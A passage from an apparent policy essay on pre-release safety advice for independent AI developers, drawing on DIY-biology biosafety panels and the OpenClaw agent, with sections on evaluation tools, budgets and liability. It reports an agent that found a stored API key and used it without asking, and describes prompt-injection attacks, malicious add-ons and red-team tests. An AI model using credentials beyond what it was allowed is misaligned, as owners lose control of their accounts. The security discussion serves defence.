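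A model host such as Hugging Face could find out more at little cost. It could ask a random sample of uploaders whether they had discussed their model's risks with anyone and, if not, why not. It could then offer free advice before publication to half of a second sample and compare what the two halves released. If only developers who had already tested their models accepted, the sceptics would have strong evidence that advice doesn't reach the people who need it. If hasty developers accepted too, it would be more likely that they hadn't asked before because nobody had offered help at the right time.

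## Can volunteers judge a model's risk in time, and who bears the cost and the blame?

Even if hasty developers accepted advice, somebody would have to judge their models quickly and correctly. Supporters and sceptics of voluntary help also disagree about whether volunteers could do this. The biosafety panel's experts were well qualified but still found it hard to judge risk. In the notice that closed the service, Bobe wrote that the experts often knew little about the person's workspace, although "context matters a lot". When a question was anonymous, they couldn't write back to ask.

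### What an AI adviser would need to see

One advantage for AI advisers is that a developer can send them the system itself. An adviser who has a model's weights can fine-tune a copy to see how easily its refusals disappear. An adviser who has only a private connection over the internet can usually just ask the model questions and read its answers. To judge an agent, the adviser needs its code and a list of everything it can reach, because a program that might be harmless with access to a calendar could be dangerous with access to a payroll.

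Checking the training data can reveal problems that tests miss. No adviser could read all 159,082 examples in the fine-tuning project that qwertt2005 posted on Hugging Face, but a simple search would show whether they included virology or malware. It could also show whether they included test questions, the mistake that misled Connor Leahy about his copy of GPT-2.

A model's test results mean little without the original model's results for comparison. Suppose a developer reports that a fine-tuned model got 60% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. If the original model got 58%, the fine-tuning has changed almost nothing. If the original got 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, the developer has added a new capability and ought to talk to a biologist.

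The adviser also has to know who will use the model or agent, but the developer may know no more about this than the adviser does. The AI assistant OpenClaw had one user when Peter Steinberger built it in November 2025. Within three months, people were running it on tens of thousands of computers that strangers could reach over the internet.

### OpenClaw outgrows its developer

Steinberger, a programmer in Vienna who had sold a successful software company, built the first version in about an hour. It passed his WhatsApp messages to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and sent back the replies. He described the early weeks in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, a February 2026 interview. On a trip to Marrakesh, he used the program to translate things and find restaurants, and he absent-mindedly sent it a voice message, which he had never designed it to handle. The agent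 identified the file type, converted the file, found the key to his OpenAI account and used it to have the recording transcribed.

Steinberger was impressed, but a safety adviser might have been alarmed. If he had asked for advice that morning, he would have described a tool for text and pictures. He didn't know that the tool would look for a credential and use it without asking, so he could not have warned anyone.

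Around New Year he put his own agent on a public Discord server so that people could watch it work. He had not yet built a sandbox to limit what the agent could touch on his computer, so its only protection was an instruction to listen only to him. Visitors tried to hack it, and enthusiasts made videos about it. By the end of January the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and had drawn 2 million visitors in a week. According to the announcement of the name OpenClaw, the project had grown far beyond what Steinberger could maintain alone. He had spent the previous few days adding maintainers and was still working out how to pay them.

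Many of the new users were not the people he had built it for. Some asked him on Discord what a terminal was. He replied that anyone who had to ask shouldn't be using OpenClaw yet, and they installed it anyway. Others connected it directly to the public internet, against his written instructions. The company Censys scanned for exposed copies on 31 January and found 21,639, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026). Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. Both figures count copies that an attacker could find, though owners may have protected some of them in other ways.

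SecurityWeek describes an attack in which criminals uploaded professional-looking add-ons to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Users who followed the instructions installed a helper program that stole their passwords and keys. In the same week, OpenClaw repaired a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a user's computer after a single click. Researchers soon found that the repair was incomplete, and OpenClaw issued another.

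Steinberger bore most of the burden himself. Fortune (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he was exhausted, was acting as his own legal and security team, was losing thousands of dollars a month on the project, and came close to deleting it.

### Twelve reports a day

People who find a security flaw in open-source software can report it privately to the maintainers, who check it and publish a notice once they have fixed it. OpenClaw counted 1,309 such reports from 10 January to 30 April 2026, or almost 12 a day. It published 535 and closed 746, or 57%, as invalid. Reports that claimed a critical flaw were the least reliable, and OpenClaw rejected 95 of those 109.

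It did not count how many of the bad reports an AI had written. In an April talk, summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger said many reports looked machine-generated. Maintainers still had to inspect them carefully, because they couldn't trust an automated system to settle every case. Other projects had the same trouble. In January the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports after too many plausible ones turned out to be baseless.

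An AI-generated report can still be correct. In February the security company AISLE said its AI system had found 15 of the 73 flaws that OpenClaw had disclosed by then. So maintainers can't safely save time by discarding every report that reads as if an AI wrote it.

OpenClaw's figures also depend on what the project counts as a flaw. Early on, Steinberger was annoyed by reports of dangers that arose only when someone put the control panel on the open internet. He had told users not to do that, and by his own account it took him a while to accept that such reports counted. The scans show that thousands of people did it anyway. An adviser who judged OpenClaw by its documentation would have underestimated the risk to those users.

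Checking reports like these would overwhelm a volunteer panel. Even if an expert could reject an invalid report in 15 minutes, rejecting all 746 would take about 187 hours. Fourteen volunteers each giving four hours a month would have had roughly 200 hours in total over the whole period, so the rejections would have left almost no time for the 535 valid reports.

### Most of the help came after the danger

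The first outside security help Steinberger describes came from a researcher who told him bluntly that the software had a problem and attached a fix. Steinberger more or less hired him on the spot. He wished more people would send fixes, since most reports came without one.

Larger organizations then began to help. Nvidia's engineers reviewed reports and strengthened the code, and Tencent, the Chinese technology company, later supplied full-time maintainers. OpenAI contributed computing power and an automated tool for finding flaws, and it hired Steinberger in mid-February. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with the company's continued support. GitHub's security course began in late April.

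The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, introduced its first full-time team in July, naming ten people, six of them engineers. It listed the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as a major one. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions while working for OpenAI, so the project's independence depends partly on the company keeping its promise to respect it.

All this help came after the code was public, and nearly all of it after OpenClaw was famous. Steinberger may have discussed safety with friends before then, but he had not built a sandbox by the time he let strangers talk to his agent. The companies had good reason to step in once they or their customers had begun to use the software. Nobody had a similar reason to help in November, when only Steinberger was using it, to text his computer.

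It is hard to say how much an adviser could have done that November. Two simple suggestions would have been to build the sandbox before inviting the public and to make the control panel refuse connections from the internet unless the owner deliberately allowed them. But Steinberger made about 6,600 changes to the code in January alone, more than 200 a day. A two-day review of one version would have been out of date by the time it was finished. For a project like this, advice is more useful at particular decisions, such as letting in strangers or opening a marketplace, than at a single release date. A downloadable model is simpler to review because its weights don't change during the review.

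Expert help has not settled every argument about OpenClaw either. Version 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and it stored users' secrets unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). By then the project had paid staff and the support of several of the world's largest technology companies.

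### What free tests can find

A lone developer in 2026 can run quite serious tests for little more than the price of computer time. Inspect, the British government's evaluation software, and EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness can both test a model on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Nvidia's garak tries a large collection of known attacks on a model and lists those that worked. AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, tests agents by hiding hostile instructions in the emails and documents they read. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, has one model hold long conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour, while a third scores the results.

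People who run OpenClaw have their own free checker, SecureClaw, which runs 55 automated tests on an installation and tightens unsafe settings. Its maker, Alex Polyakov, told SecurityWeek that the tool makes prompt injection harder but does not solve the problem. In a prompt injection attack, the kind AgentDojo simulates, an agent obeys instructions planted in something it reads.

These tools leave large gaps. WMDP tests whether a model can answer questions about dangerous facts, not whether it could guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. Its questions are public, so they may be in the model's training data. None of these tools is much use for a protein-design model, which produces molecules instead of answers. And garak tests only attacks that are already known.

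Results also depend on how the tester sets up the software. In February, *Agents of Chaos* described how twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused some alarming failures. OpenClaw objected that the researchers had switched off its safeguards and given the agents broad control of their computers. This is a reasonable objection to how people read the results, but some users run agents in much the same way. In his February interview, Steinberger said that every engineer he knew let coding agents work without asking permission.

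A security audit of OpenClaw provides some evidence of what automated checks miss. OpenClaw's maintainers were already using three scanning tools when the security company Trail of Bits audited the code. The auditors, who combined AI tools with human review, confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). One lesson was that if an owner withdraws someone's access, any task the agent is already doing for that person should stop at once. To notice a fault like that, a reviewer has to think about what the owner would expect. Some of the flaws may have been in new code, so the audit doesn't prove that the scanners overlooked all 24.

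The audit was part of a scheme that OpenAI funds for open-source projects. As OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains, security engineers check each finding before it reaches the maintainers and help write the fix. They begin by talking to the maintainers, which addresses the biosafety panel's complaint about context. In Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, one participant praised this conversation because it let them explain which parts of the code earlier reviewers had neglected. Another said the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days and that its reports were the best the project had received that year. Companies tend to publish comments from their most satisfied clients, but these suggest that AI tools work well when experts screen the results.

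Good review also takes a lot of labour. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for the scheme's first week, when they proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. The scheme is for important software that people already use, so an independent developer with an unpublished model would not qualify.

### A budget for an advice service

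A service for independent developers could be much smaller. The hours below are invented, but they cover the steps a careful review of one small model or agent would need.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Talking to the developer and reading the documents | 2 |
| Running tests and comparing the results with the original model's | 5 |
| Having a specialist interpret the results | 4 |
| Getting a second opinion | 2 |
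| Writing the answer and following it up | 2 |
| Total | 15 |

The biosafety panel had 14 members in early 2014. If 14 AI experts each gave four hours a month, that would total 672 hours a year, enough for about 45 requests. This assumes somebody else does the administration, which took up much of Bobe's first six months.

Volunteers would also be slow. One person giving four hours a month would need almost four months to finish one review. Five people could share the work and finish within a month, though coordinating would take some of their time. A full-time adviser could do it in two days, and is the only option fast enough for a developer who plans to publish at the weekend.

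Handling 200 requests a year would take the service 3,000 hours, or about two full-time staff. At $150,000 each a year including overheads, they would cost $300,000, or $1,500 a request. A volunteer panel that received the same 200 requests would end its first year with 155 unanswered, and would need more than three years to clear them.

Volunteers could do better by sorting requests first. Spending half an hour on each of the 200 would take 100 hours and leave time for 38 full reviews. The panel could keep up if fewer than one request in five needed a full review, which seems plausible because most models are harmless. But a quick look could miss something, such as the soil bacteria in one amateur's supposedly simple level 1 work.

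The estimate of 200 requests a year may also be far too low. If Hugging Face gains a thousand models a day, that is about one request for every 1,800 new models. If a host advertised the service to every uploader, requests could fill its capacity for the year in an afternoon.

### Who paid for the biology schemes

Outside funders paid for most of DIY biology's safety work, and the results lasted for very different lengths of time.

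| Funder | What it supported | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson Center and Sloan Foundation | Ask a Biosafety Expert, from 2013 | The service closed and asked for new funders |
| Open Philanthropy | Safety work in community labs, with $706,750 over three years from 2017 | A training camp in 2019 and a 250-page handbook in 2020 |
| AXA Research Fund | JOGL's microgrants, from April 2020 | The safety Board was inactive by late 2020, though JOGL was still reviewing grant applications in February 2021 |

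The expert panel may have continued after the Wilson Center's support ended. But funding did not guarantee that advice would continue. AXA funded projects on JOGL, and the Board that was supposed to advise those projects stopped first. One Board member blamed a lack of time and money, saying that JOGL didn't have the resources to check whether people had been trained.

Open Philanthropy's grant had the most lasting result, a handbook that other people could use without its authors' help. JOGL's Board borrowed from a draft of the handbook, although four of the dozen or so authors also sat on the Board. Todd Kuiken had a part in all three schemes, so much of what DIY biologists learned about safety passed from one grant to the next through him and a few colleagues. AI funders could get a similar benefit by paying for published case reports and test methods as well as for answers to individual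 developers.

But reviewing a developer's model takes people as well as a handbook, and a funder has to keep paying their salaries. Open Philanthropy's grant was about $236,000 a year, somewhat less than the two advisers in the budget would cost. Even established funders can disappear. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Wilson Center to cut its work to the minimum the law required, and it soon lost most of its staff.

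Another source of funding, as with OpenClaw, is companies that depend on the software. Their support may last longer than a grant, but only successful projects can get it, and success comes after release. The students and hobbyists who most need advice before release haven't yet made anything a company would pay to protect.

### What the law says about careless free advice

A volunteer who advises a stranger could be sued over the advice. DIYbio.org tried to prevent this with a disclaimer stating that its answers were for educational purposes only and came without any guarantee. Users were to rely on their own judgement, and neither DIYbio.org nor its staff, agents or collaborators would be liable for any damages, even if they had been negligent. The disclaimer also covered harm from a failure to answer, which was sensible because the panel had a backlog.

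Fear of liability was also one reason JOGL's Board members chose not to approve projects. One member told Wexler and colleagues that anyone who takes formal responsibility for a project accepts some liability, which would make it harder to recruit biosafety professionals.

Their caution had some basis, because people can be legally liable for advice they give for free. In an English case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2017, an architect had helped friends with an expensive garden project without charging them. They fell out and the friends sued. The court held that there was no contract, but that she still had to use reasonable skill in whatever professional work she chose to do. She later won because a judge found that she had not been careless, but by then the dispute had gone on for years.

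American courts generally apply a similar rule to services that protect people from physical harm. Someone who takes on such a task without pay must do it with reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger or if others rely on the work. In some circumstances the duty extends to strangers who get hurt. A biosafety expert who wrongly told an amateur that a culture was harmless could therefore face claims from injured neighbours as well as from the amateur.

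AI advisers may be somewhat safer from lawsuits than biology advisers. If an agent spams people or leaks a password, the losses are mostly financial, and courts are less willing to make a careless adviser pay for a stranger's financial losses than for physical injuries. If a criminal misuses a model, the adviser can argue that the criminal and the developer caused the harm. Neither argument is certain to succeed, especially if somebody dies.

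Liability also depends on the form of the advice. In 1991 an American appeals court refused to hold the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* liable after two readers who relied on the book ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A general guide to testing models resembles that book more than a private message telling one developer to go ahead does. But the publisher had not written the book, so the ruling would not necessarily protect an expert who wrote a bad guide.

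Advisers can reduce the risk by reporting what they did. "The model refused 380 of 400 harmful requests, and we did not test it in Spanish" is much harder to misread than "you should be fine", and the developer can see from it what still needs checking.

### Waivers, insurance and salaries

A service could protect its advisers in several ways, none of which covers everything.

| Protection | If the developer sues | If a stranger sues | Legal costs |
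|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Often helps | Rarely helps | Not covered |
| US law protecting volunteers | Covers ordinary carelessness | Covers ordinary carelessness | Not covered |
| Insurance | Pays up to a limit | Pays up to a limit | Usually covered |
| Employment | Employer usually pays | Employer usually pays | Usually covered |

Waivers are the cheapest option. In the 1963 case that established English liability for careless statements, a bank that had given a free, misleading reference for a customer won because it had stated that it took no responsibility. American courts enforce many waivers of ordinary negligence, but seldom of gross negligence. English law doesn't let a business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury.

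DIYbio.org's disclaimer had two further weaknesses. It treated using the service as agreement, and judges are often sceptical of terms that users never had to read or accept. A box to tick, like the one on JOGL's grant form, would have been stronger. More seriously, a waiver can't bind someone who never used the service, such as the owner of a hacked computer.

The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 fills some of that gap. It protects unpaid volunteers for non-profit organisations and government bodies from liability for harm they cause through ordinary negligence while doing their assigned work. It does not cover gross negligence or recklessness, and an informal network might have trouble showing that it qualified. The Act also does not protect the organisation, so an injured person could still sue the service and put it out of business, even if no volunteer had to pay damages.

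Mehlman and colleagues' plan for a community review board could add to this problem. If courts presumed that an experimenter who followed the board's advice had acted reasonably, an injured neighbour who couldn't recover damages from the experimenter might sue the reviewers instead. Any such presumption would need to come with protection for the reviewers.

Insurance pays for a lawyer as well as for damages, and even a baseless claim is expensive to fight. Mehlman and colleagues think Ask a Biosafety Expert closed because of the cost of insurance. A larger organisation can spread the premium over many activities, so a new AI service would probably do better inside a university or an established charity than on its own.

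Paid staff can answer within days and usually get liability cover through their employer. Government advisers are the best protected, because someone harmed by a US federal employee's carelessness at work must generally sue the government, which is immune for many policy decisions. But a public agency can be slow to start. In the meantime, a charity could employ two advisers and ask volunteers only about specialised matters such as virology. The charity would have to buy insurance for all of them, and the price is hard to predict because insurers have seen so few claims over AI safety advice.
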